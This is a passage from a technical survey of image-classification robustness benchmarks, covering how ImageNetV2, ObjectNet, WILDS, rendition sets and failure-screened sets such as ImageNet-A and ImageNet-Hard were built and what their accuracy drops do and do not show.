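| Simple CIFAR-10 model from before deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best ImageNet model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
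| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

### Overfitting or harder pictures

Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new one. If A stands for a model's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The term A(S) − A(D) is the *adaptivity gap*, or how much years of tuning on the old test images have inflated the score. A(D) − A(D′) is the *distribution gap*, which comes from differences between the two collections. A(D′) − A(S′) is sampling error. With 10,000 new images, it is at most about one point in either direction, far too small to explain the drop.

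A single model's scores cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but a series of models can. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. For ImageNet, a straight line describes the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

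A model with 60% accuracy on the old set scores about 46% on the new one, and a model with 80% scores about 69%. Each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones, and for CIFAR-10 it came with 1.69 points. The order of the models hardly changed. This is good evidence against overfitting that grows with every new model, though tuning could still have raised all the scores by a similar amount.

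Recht and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how harder pictures could produce such a line. Each picture has a difficulty, and difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets a picture of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over all pictures, its accuracy is

A = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

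If σ² = 1 in both test sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with skill 1.2 falls from 80% to 69%, and that of one with skill 0.2 falls from 56% to 42%. These numbers are close to the real ones for ResNet-152 and AlexNet, although the calculation involves no overfitting. The model is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest, uniform increase in difficulty is enough to make weaker classifiers lose more accuracy. Later researchers used the fitted line as the baseline for *effective robustness*, a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

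It remained unclear why the new pictures should be harder, given that the selection frequencies seemed to match.

### The trouble with ten workers per image

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the selection frequencies did not really match. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how readily people in general would accept an image. Suppose seven of the ten tick a picture. If it comes from the original validation set, it has already passed ImageNet's own filter, so it is probably a clear picture that scored low by chance. If it comes from the raw Flickr results, where most pictures are poor, it is more likely to be a mediocre picture that scored high by chance. Matching the two by their score of 0.7 pairs a better old picture with a worse new one. The error for each image is random, but the errors do not cancel out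 across thousands of images, so the new set ends up with worse pictures on average.

Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified model to show how the number of workers affects the matched set. They assume that true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β for the raw pool and α + 1 and β for the original images. If n workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which a fraction n / (n + α + β) is distributed like the original images and the rest like the raw pool. With α = β = 2, that fraction is 71% for ten workers and 91% for forty, and it stays below 100% for any finite number of workers.

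To test this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, with old and new side by side. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both averages rose, probably because the new study admitted only workers with a good record, but the original images now had the higher average. Engstrom and colleagues also found signs of the same bias in the earlier study's data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

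They then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original set. Reweighting the images by the new 40-worker measurements shrank the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. That estimate still contains some of the bias because it too relies on a finite number of workers. A standard correction, which recomputes the result with one worker left out at a time and extrapolates, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. The failed matching accounts for at least half of the original drop in all three estimates.

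The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some workers are more willing than others to select any image, and the correction ignores this, so the true remainder may be smaller. The original images have also passed two rounds of judging, one when ImageNet was built and one in the replication, while the new images have passed only the replication's. If people's idea of a "throne" changed a little between the rounds, the original images satisfy both versions of it. Any gap left after that could be a real difference between the collections, or overfitting. The corrected scores fit a line with a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the old. They do not clearly gain less either, so there is still no sign of growing overfitting.

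Models do score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, and Recht and colleagues had themselves blamed slightly "harder" images. The objection changes what that drop means, because ImageNetV2 is somewhat harder than the original test set, and people also accept its pictures less readily.

The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 needs a separate explanation, because nobody used selection frequencies to build that set. Recht and colleagues gave nine graduate students the images that were hardest for models in the old and new sets, and on average the students did about equally well on both. A neural network trained to tell old images from new ones got at most 53.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. About 8% of the old test images are near-duplicates of other CIFAR-10 images, which makes the old set slightly too easy, but this explains at most one percentage point of the drop. No single factor the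 researchers tested accounts for the rest.

### ObjectNet: photographs taken to order

People who upload pictures to Flickr usually choose a good angle and a sensible setting, such as a chair upright on a floor or a teapot on a table. To test how classifiers do without these habits, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to take new pictures at home. They chose the background, rotation and viewpoint at random.

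ObjectNet started with 420 classes of common household objects. It dropped 55 because they were impossible to move (beds), unsafe to handle (fire alarms), confusing or otherwise unsuitable, and another 52 because too few workers owned them. The remaining 313 classes include 113 shared with ImageNet.

A worker went through these steps for each picture:

1. The worker's phone listed ten objects, and the worker picked one that was in the house. Objects with few pictures so far came up more often, which kept the classes fairly even in size.
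2. The phone named a room: kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom.
3. An animated box with labelled sides, such as the front and top of a chair, turned to show one of 50 rotations. The box stood in for the object, because a picture of a real chair might have led workers to choose chairs that looked like it.
4. The phone showed whether to take the picture from above, from the side or at 45 degrees.
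5. The worker posed the object, lined it up with an outline of the box on the camera screen, and took the photograph.

Workers matched the requested rotations to within about 20 degrees. The instructions allow 4 × 50 × 3 = 600 combinations, but the average class has about 160 pictures, so a typical class covers at most about a quarter of them.

Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures that 5,982 workers sent in. Nearly a quarter of the submissions were photographs of a screen, from workers who did not have the object. Another fifth came from places where many workers shared the same rooms. Barbu and colleagues told the people checking the pictures to reject only clear violations, so that difficult views would stay in.

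ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid using the pictures to update a model. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide, which testers must remove before running a model. The border is meant to let anyone who searches the web for copies recognise an ObjectNet picture that has ended up in a training set.

Barbu and colleagues tested six well-known classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. All of them scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 reached 29% on ObjectNet. Newer models did better on both sets, but the gap did not close. In a preliminary test, seven people were asked which objects a scene contained, and they were right about 95% of the time. Their task was slightly easier than the models' task, since a person could name several objects.

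### Do the random poses explain the drop?

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the randomised conditions. They ranked the conditions for each class from best to worst and averaged over the classes. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They report that using only the better conditions restores most of the lost accuracy.

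The ranking exaggerates these differences, however. With about 40 pictures per background in each class and an accuracy near 29%, luck alone would put the best of four backgrounds more than ten points above the worst, even if the background had no effect on accuracy. The figures for rotation and viewpoint are inflated in the same way. The conditions may well matter a great deal, but this calculation does not measure how much. A better test would rank the conditions on half of the pictures and measure the gap on the other half.

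Barbu and colleagues' other evidence comes from *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model a little further on new data. They made a one-time exception to their own rule and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, to 45% with 16, but only to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. If ObjectNet were hard only because phone pictures of homes have a particular look, a model should adapt to it quickly. The slow gains suggest something harder to learn, but training the whole network might have helped more, because retraining the last layer doesn't change the features that the model extracts from an image.

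### Cropping out the rest of the room

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, raises the more basic objection that some of the drop may occur because the pictures don't show which object a model is meant to name. Unlike ImageNet's close-ups, ObjectNet pictures show a room, often with several objects in it, and a model that names the table under the teapot gets no credit. Barbu and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it was among a model's five best guesses, but all five can name other things in the scene.

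Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the models only what was inside. Accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 points compared with the published ObjectNet scores, and by 20 to 30 points when he used his own code for both the full and the cropped pictures. The second comparison is like for like, but his scores on the full pictures were lower than those Barbu and colleagues had reported. Borji suspected a difference in how the images were prepared but could not check, because the original code was not available. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% on the full pictures to 70% on the cropped ones. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which presents a family of large image models, also reports a clear improvement from cropping to the object.

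Cropping removes competing objects, but it also enlarges the labelled object, so the network receives it in more detail, and it removes most of the background that Barbu and colleagues had deliberately varied. A person who already knew the answer drew the boxes, and a classifier in use would not have that help. Correcting a flaw in the test therefore does not explain all of the gain. Even with cropping, a large gap to ImageNet remained, and Borji still considers ObjectNet a hard and useful test.

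Borji disagrees with Barbu and colleagues about the pictures in ObjectNet. They describe the objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, with backgrounds that are often not very cluttered. Borji found the scenes more cluttered than ImageNet's and thought even people would struggle with many of the pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the human score of 95% that Barbu and colleagues report. But his impression comes from looking through examples and their score comes from only seven people, so neither settles how well people do on ObjectNet.

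### Photographs taken by blind people

ObjectNet's workers took their pictures for the dataset, whereas blind people often photograph objects to find out what they are holding or facing. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) introduced the first public collection of such photographs, together with the questions the photographers asked about them. The photographers could not check the results, so some pictures are blurred or dark, or show a finger over the lens. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, turned VizWiz photographs into VizWiz-Classification, a test set for 200 ImageNet classes. They left out breeds of dog and cat, which take an expert to tell apart, and "nail", which in the picture captions often meant a fingernail. The best of 100 models scored 57.2%, against 87.0% on ImageNet as a whole. ResNet-50 scored 37.1% on the pictures with quality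 faults and 47.7% on the clean ones. It reaches 76.1% on ImageNet, so poor picture quality is probably only part of the reason for the drop. Most models did slightly better on this set than on ObjectNet, by 3.4 points on average. Because the set is limited to ImageNet classes, it does not test how well models recognise objects such as guide canes and Braille displays. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) points out that popular benchmarks lack such objects, and reports that CLIP recognises them less well than ordinary ones.

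### WILDS: dividing data by origin

Many labelled collections record where or when each picture was taken. A researcher can create a natural shift without new photographs by training on pictures from some places or times and testing on pictures from others. The datasets in WILDS work this way. They have their own training sets and classes, so they have no direct link to ImageNet.

Its iWildCam dataset contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The task is to name the animal, out of 182 species. Koh and colleagues put more than 200 of the cameras in the training set and kept others for testing. A random split would have put photographs from the same camera, with the same trees in the background, in both the training and test sets. A new camera changes the background, light and angle, as well as how often each species appears,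 so the test combines covariate shift with label shift.

The score is *macro F1*, because plain accuracy would barely reflect how well a model identifies rare animals. For ocelots, precision, P, is the share of the model's "ocelot" answers that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of ocelot pictures that it labels "ocelot". The F1 score for ocelots is 2PR / (P + R), and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all species, each with equal weight. A standard neural network scored 47.0 on unseen photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras.

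Camelyon17 applies the same idea to hospitals. It has 455,954 images of lymph-node tissue, each 96 × 96 pixels, from five hospitals. The model must decide whether each image contains tumour tissue. The test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and how they stain the tissue. Judging by similar datasets, staining is the most important difference. Half of the images show tumours, so there is no label shift and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

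Accuracy fell from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 70.3% on the new one, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If a single run beats another by five points there, that is weak evidence of a better method.

### What to compare the new places with

Each of these drops is the difference between scores on two sets of pictures. If the new hospital's slides were harder to read, accuracy would be lower there even for a model trained on them. Koh and colleagues give the example of densely planted wheat, which is hard to count wherever the training pictures come from.

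The cleanest comparison would test two models on the same pictures, one trained on other places and the other on the test places. There are seldom enough labelled pictures from the test places to do this, so for several of its datasets WILDS replaces only some of the second model's ordinary training data with pictures from those places. One of these datasets, FMoW, contains 523,846 satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. It is also divided by time, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. The ordinary model got 32.3% right in the region where it did worst, and the model trained on some of the later images got 48.6%. Harder test pictures cannot explain that gap, because both models classified images from the same later period.

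The published drops for iWildCam and Camelyon17 lack this safeguard. That is probably fine for iWildCam, because its test cameras were chosen at random from several hundred, so the two groups should be about equally difficult. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so part of its 22.9-point drop could be due to one hospital whose images are unusually difficult to classify.

WILDS also can't show how often a change of place or time lowers a model's performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which it did. They left out datasets in which the drop was too small, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations.

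They hoped that knowing the origin of each training picture would help researchers build models that ignore it. In their own tests, three training methods that use this information mostly failed to help. One of them, CORAL, which trains a network to extract similar features from pictures of every origin, raised the iWildCam score from 31.0 to 32.8 but lowered Camelyon17 accuracy from 70.3% to 59.5%.

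### What each method controls

| Method | What stays the same | What changes by design | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated collection (ImageNetV2) | Classes, website, search method, annotation task | Only the individual pictures | Date, annotators, difficulty |
| Photographs to order (ObjectNet) | The names of the 113 shared classes | Background, rotation, viewpoint | Cameras, lighting, size of the object, clutter, which objects people own |
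| Division by origin (iWildCam, Camelyon17) | Classes and task | Camera or hospital | Everything that differs between places, including difficulty |

The drops of about 12, 40 to 45 and 23 points cannot be used to rank these shifts by severity, because the models differ and the Camelyon17 task has two classes while ImageNet has a thousand. Each drop also includes the effects of the uncontrolled changes listed in the last column of the table.

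Comparisons within a single set are often more informative. The three versions of ImageNetV2 come from one pool of candidates, so the 14-point gap between them shows fairly directly how much the choice of pictures matters. ObjectNet's conditions were assigned at random, so a difference between kitchens and bedrooms is evidence about the effect of backgrounds, provided that the rejected pictures did not upset the balance. Comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet does not isolate that effect, because the cameras, lighting and photographers' aims also changed. iWildCam and Camelyon17 are less suited to such comparisons, because a camera or hospital label does not identify what differs about the place. To find out whether staining causes the drop at a new hospital, a researcher would have to create a synthetic shift by changing the slides' colours by computer, then test the model again.

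## Drawings, paintings and sketches of the same classes

A drawing of a dog keeps the dog's shape but loses the texture of its fur and often the colour. A *rendition* is any depiction of an object other than an ordinary photograph, such as a painting, a toy or a sketch. Test sets of renditions measure how well a classifier trained on photographs recognises objects without their usual surface appearance. They are a large shift for models trained on ImageNet, whose rules allow only photographs.

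### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to match the ImageNet validation set, with about 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name, limited the results to black and white, and took 100 images per class. They then deleted by hand the images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 images remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some classes contain fewer than 50 distinct drawings. The paper mentions no second check of the labels.

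AlexNet, which classifies 56.5% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, scored 12.0% on the sketches. It classified a stethoscope as a hook and an Afghan hound as a mop. Wang and colleagues suspect it relied on a curve or a patch of fur instead of the whole object. Their own training method, which discourages a network from recognising classes by small patches, raised the score only to 13.1%.

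### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and many more styles, but only 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted classes with plenty of renditions, such as strawberries rather than radiators, and they wanted wrong answers to be clear mistakes. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the images for ImageNet-R mainly from Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the pictures that were renditions of the intended class, and graduate students then removed images with a wrong label or more than one label. Hendrycks and colleagues also added line drawings from an existing set, apparently ImageNet-Sketch, after removing mirrored duplicates, all-black pictures and a faulty "pirate ship" class. If that is the source, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch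 share images, and an average over both counts some drawings twice.

ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of ImageNet-R and 7.9% of the original validation images of the same 200 classes, a gap of 56 points. A smaller gap does not always mean a better model. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples had a gap of 43.5 points but made more mistakes on both sets (68.6% on ImageNet-R and 25.1% on the original images).

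Both sets count as natural shifts because their makers found the renditions on the web and did not compute them from photographs, though a cartoon is hardly a "natural image" in the everyday sense. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), for example, lists both among the natural benchmarks. The flipped copies in ImageNet-Sketch are altered images, but they were added to increase the number of images, not to test robustness.

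### DomainNet and the first ImageNet-D

Unlike ImageNet-R, which mixes styles such as tattoos and toys, DomainNet separates its images by style, so a model can be scored on each one. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset. It has 345 classes in six domains: real images (mostly photographs), paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics, and quick drawings by players of the online game "Quick, Draw!". For the first five, the researchers searched the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting". Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours checking the results. Two checked each image, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted, 423,500 of 1.2 million. For the sixth, they took 500 drawings per class from the game, which stores each drawing as a series of points, and joined the points into lines.

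DomainNet has its own training data and class list, so an ImageNet classifier cannot be tested on it directly. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) adapted it into ImageNet-D. They mapped the 164 DomainNet classes that overlap with ImageNet to 463 ImageNet classes. For a picture of a bird, any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes counts as correct, and for a dog, any of 132. Automatic name matching had put "hot dog" under "dog", so they corrected the list by hand.

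The table gives the share of images that two ImageNet classifiers got wrong. EfficientNet-L2 is much larger than ResNet-50.

| Domain | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 40.1% | 29.2% |
| Painting | 65.1% | 42.7% |
| Clip art | 76.0% | 45.0% |
| Sketch | 82.0% | 56.4% |
| Infographic | 89.6% | 77.9% |
| Quick drawing | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Style does not explain all of this. With the merged classes, ResNet-50 misclassifies 12.1% of the ImageNet validation images. Its error is 28 percentage points higher on DomainNet's real images, and another 42 points higher on the sketches.

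Some errors also occur because the model labels the medium instead of the object. ResNet-50 often labelled clip art and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". Nearly half of its predictions for sketches were outside the 164 classes. When Rusak and colleagues excluded those sketches, its error on the rest was 65.6%, though this probably also removed many of the hardest drawings. ObjectNet has a similar problem when models label the table under a teapot instead of the teapot.

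The name "ImageNet-D" refers to two unrelated test sets, and scores on them are not comparable. The older set covers 164 classes and includes domains such as clip art and sketches. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave the same name to a set of images made with Stable Diffusion, which covers 113 classes. If a paper reports only "ImageNet-D accuracy" without any of these details, it is unclear which set was used.

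### Photographs among the renditions

The rendition sets contain some photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) hand-checked 1,000 random images from each of 12 test sets. They sorted the images by texture. An image with fine surface detail counted as "natural", one with flat or simplified surfaces as a rendition, and a mixture, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, as ambiguous. "Natural" here therefore means roughly "photographic", which differs from its meaning in "natural shift".

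By the hand count, photographs make up 2.2% of ImageNet-R, 4.9% of ImageNet-Sketch and 10.1% of DomainNet's paintings. Conversely, 11.1% of DomainNet's "real" images are renditions. These figures suggest that contamination is a minor problem for ImageNet-R. The paper describes it as considerable, but relies there on an automatic classifier's estimate of 9.8% photographs, which is less reliable than the hand count.

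The paper also lists 50,889 images for ImageNet-Sketch, slightly more than the 50,000 its makers report. Its counts for DomainNet's six domains add up to 596,006, so the total of 569,010 in DomainNet's original paper probably has two digits swapped.

### Removing the closest matches from the training data

Training sets gathered from the whole web don't follow ImageNet's photo rule. CLIP models do far better on renditions than ImageNet classifiers, and they may have seen many renditions in training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested one version of this idea in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. They found near-copies of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images (3.1%) in LAION-400M, but of only 18 in the ImageNet training set. For ImageNet-R the numbers were 297 and 104. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches least like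 its training data, and up to 69% of those with near-copies in it. This does not prove that the copies caused the difference, because clear, popular drawings may be both easier to recognise and more widely copied.

To test the cause directly, they removed the closest matches and trained CLIP again from scratch. They measured the similarity of two images, sim(t, x), by comparing the features that a CLIP model extracts from them. For each test image t, they found its nearest neighbour in the ImageNet training set:

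s(t) = the largest value of sim(t, x) over all ImageNet training images x

The researchers started with the ImageNet training set and a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, which has about 200 million images. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was.

| Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
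|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million, too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million, too similar to ImageNet-R | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million, too similar to any of six test sets | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy fell by only a few points. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 30 points below the retrained CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage, and that CLIP had probably learned more general features from a large, varied training set.

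The procedure did not remove whole styles. If a test image showed a sketched dog, the procedure deleted very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other things. The paper acknowledges this and says that removing a whole style would require a classifier that could reliably recognise it.

### Removing the style itself

In the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on most of them to identify photographs and renditions, and ran the classifiers on the 200 million web images. They set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted as photographs or as renditions in a labelled validation set were classified correctly. Even at this strict setting, the classifiers identified 7.9% of the web images, or about 16 million, as renditions. At the ordinary setting, the share was 13.9%. For the ImageNet training set, the shares were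 0.4% at the strict setting and 1.2% at the ordinary one. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 study's most heavily pruned training set.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on cleaned versions of five photographic test sets and seven rendition sets, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five DomainNet domains. The cleaned versions keep only the images that the classifiers could place with confidence.

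| Training images | Photographic test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, but accuracy on photographs did not fall, so the photographs-only set was not just worse training data. The comparison with random web images is weaker because the strict filter also removed every ambiguous image, 64% of the web data. The training set in the middle row avoids this problem by adding only clear renditions to the photographs, and that alone more than doubles accuracy on renditions.

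On the original, uncleaned test sets, the model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions, and the model trained on random images scored 40.7%. The photographs left in those sets probably raise the first model's score a little, but the cleaning also removed many borderline renditions, keeping only 15,847 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R.

The results of the two studies are compatible, even though the second rejects the conclusion of the first. Deleting the nearest matches lowers accuracy by only a few points because millions of other renditions remain, whereas deleting nearly all renditions lowers it by more than 20. The 2023 study raised the possibility that a model could recognise a sketched dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, but neither experiment isolates this effect.

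Models learn something about renditions from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, although a few renditions that the filter missed may account for part of it. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

### Reading a high ImageNet-R score

A high ImageNet-R score is good evidence that a web-scale model can recognise cartoons, toys and paintings, but weak evidence that it can handle a style it has never seen. Li and colleagues made a similar argument about corruptions when they built LAION-C, but the evidence for renditions is stronger because researchers removed the style from the training data and measured how much performance fell. The argument also fits the finding by Zimmerli and colleagues that larger training sets helped much more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C.

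It is less certain that the result extends to the largest models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used one fairly small CLIP design and at most 57 million images. On most rendition sets, the photographs-only model reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on the same number of random web images, and this ratio barely changed between 4 and 57 million images. They expect the ratio to hold at larger scales, which is plausible, but models trained on billions of images are far outside the range they tested.

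If one web-scale model scores five points higher than another on ImageNet-R, it may generalise better, or its training data may have included more drawings and other renditions. Testers can separate these explanations only if they know roughly what share of each training set consists of renditions, or can retrain the models on matched data.

ImageNet-R still serves its original purpose for networks trained only on ImageNet, where renditions are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled images from the wider ImageNet collection lowered its ImageNet-R error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) use it this way in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, where they measure how differently an ImageNet classifier responds to different classes, based on which of its connections contribute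 most to the result. For ResNet-50, the average separation between classes was 0.227 on ImageNet and 0.078 on ImageNet-R.

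## Images kept because models get them wrong

The renditions in ImageNet-R are hard for ordinary classifiers because people searched for unusual styles. Researchers can also collect hard images without deciding in advance what makes them hard, by running a classifier on a large pool and keeping the images it gets wrong. This selection rule is a *failure screen*, and the images it keeps are its survivors. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-Hard all began this way. A screen also tends to keep mislabelled images, because a model that names the object correctly is then counted as wrong, so the quality of the set depends heavily on the checking done afterwards.

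### Making ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test without images that a classifier can solve by a shortcut, such as recognising a cow from the pasture behind it. As with ImageNet-R, they chose 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse. They also left out classes that often form a backdrop ("valley") and products that had changed since 2012 ("iPod"). Then they worked through each class:

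1. They downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had tagged with the class.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. One was an ordinary ImageNet network that could answer only with the 200 classes, and the other had extra training on those classes. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%, they deleted the photograph.
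3. They made a shortlist in which any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, appears at most 15 times.
4. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear photographs that showed only one of them.

For dragonflies, 8,925 of the 81,413 photographs passed the screen, and 1,452 of those were shortlisted. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers score about 90% or more on the original validation images of the same classes, but most scored below 10% on ImageNet-A when it came out. Their mistakes can be erratic. For example, classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

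### Zooming in

Some of these photographs become easy when the object is larger. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how much an image's framing matters. They resized each image to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. They then divided each resized version into a 3 × 3 grid and cut a 224 × 224-pixel crop centred on each cell, padding the edges where the image was too small. This produced 324 crops per original image.

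An image counted as solvable if a model classified at least one crop of it correctly. By this measure, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.8% to 96.8%, and even AlexNet's rose from 56.2% to 90.0%. The measure is generous because picking the right crop requires knowing the answer. A model that made 324 different guesses, one per crop, would name the right one of 1,000 classes 32.4% of the time without looking at the image.

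Comparing crop positions is more informative, since every position gets a similar number of tries. On ImageNet-A, the share of solvable images was about 25 points lower at the worst outer position than at the centre. The gap was about 23 points on ObjectNet and only 1 to 5 points on the other sets. Taesiri and colleagues call this a *centre bias*. In ObjectNet, they trace it to the tall, narrow format of phone pictures. The instructions to line up each object with an outline on the screen probably also contributed.

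A model can exploit the bias without being given the correct label. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and cropped the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. (Their main results table gives 0.21% as the starting point.) Images selected because a model got them wrong include some it got wrong by chance, so accuracy should rise a little on a second test even without the bias. But a newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.17% in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, so chance probably explains little of the rise.

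Object size is a better explanation. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied the main ImageNet-A rule to ImageNet's validation images. In the correctly labelled images that the rule kept, the object typically covered 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images of those classes. A better score on ImageNet-A may therefore partly reflect better handling of small objects near the centre. CLIP's accuracy, however, fell when Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in or out at the centre.

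### Making ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues wanted a test that models could not solve through better framing, so they used the 324 crops to screen images. They did the screening with CLIP ViT-L/14, the most accurate of their six models on most of the test sets.

1. They kept an image only if CLIP got all 324 crops wrong. The candidates came from ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and a new version of ImageNet-C. For the last, they corrupted the full photographs instead of the usual central crops and used six corruptions on which CLIP did badly. This left 13,925 images.
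2. They removed 295 with obvious faults, such as an all-black picture labelled "great white shark".
3. The first author flagged 3,133 of the rest as doubtful. Three students judged all of these, and 38 others judged 50 each. A doubtful image stayed if all three students accepted its label, or if two did and every other student who saw it agreed. This removed 2,280 images.
4. They removed 370 images from classes that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

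The final set has 10,980 images, each under the licence terms of its source. A model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Taesiri and colleagues inspected images by hand and estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still wrong or doubtful despite the checks.

### The filter affects the ranking

Taesiri and colleagues measured the top-1 accuracies in the table using one standard crop per image. ViT-B/32 is a transformer trained to classify ImageNet images.

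| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |

ResNet-50 and CLIP score within a point of each other on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, which kept images that ResNet-50 got wrong, CLIP is 71 points ahead. On ImageNet-Hard, which kept images that CLIP got wrong, CLIP scores below even AlexNet. Models closely related to CLIP also score low on ImageNet-Hard. A version that takes larger images scored 2.0%, and none of 68 OpenCLIP models reached 16%, while the best model, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0%. When Guo ran 103 classifiers on samples of both sets, the model used to select the images came last each time. A fair comparison on such a set has to leave out that model and treat closely related models with caution.

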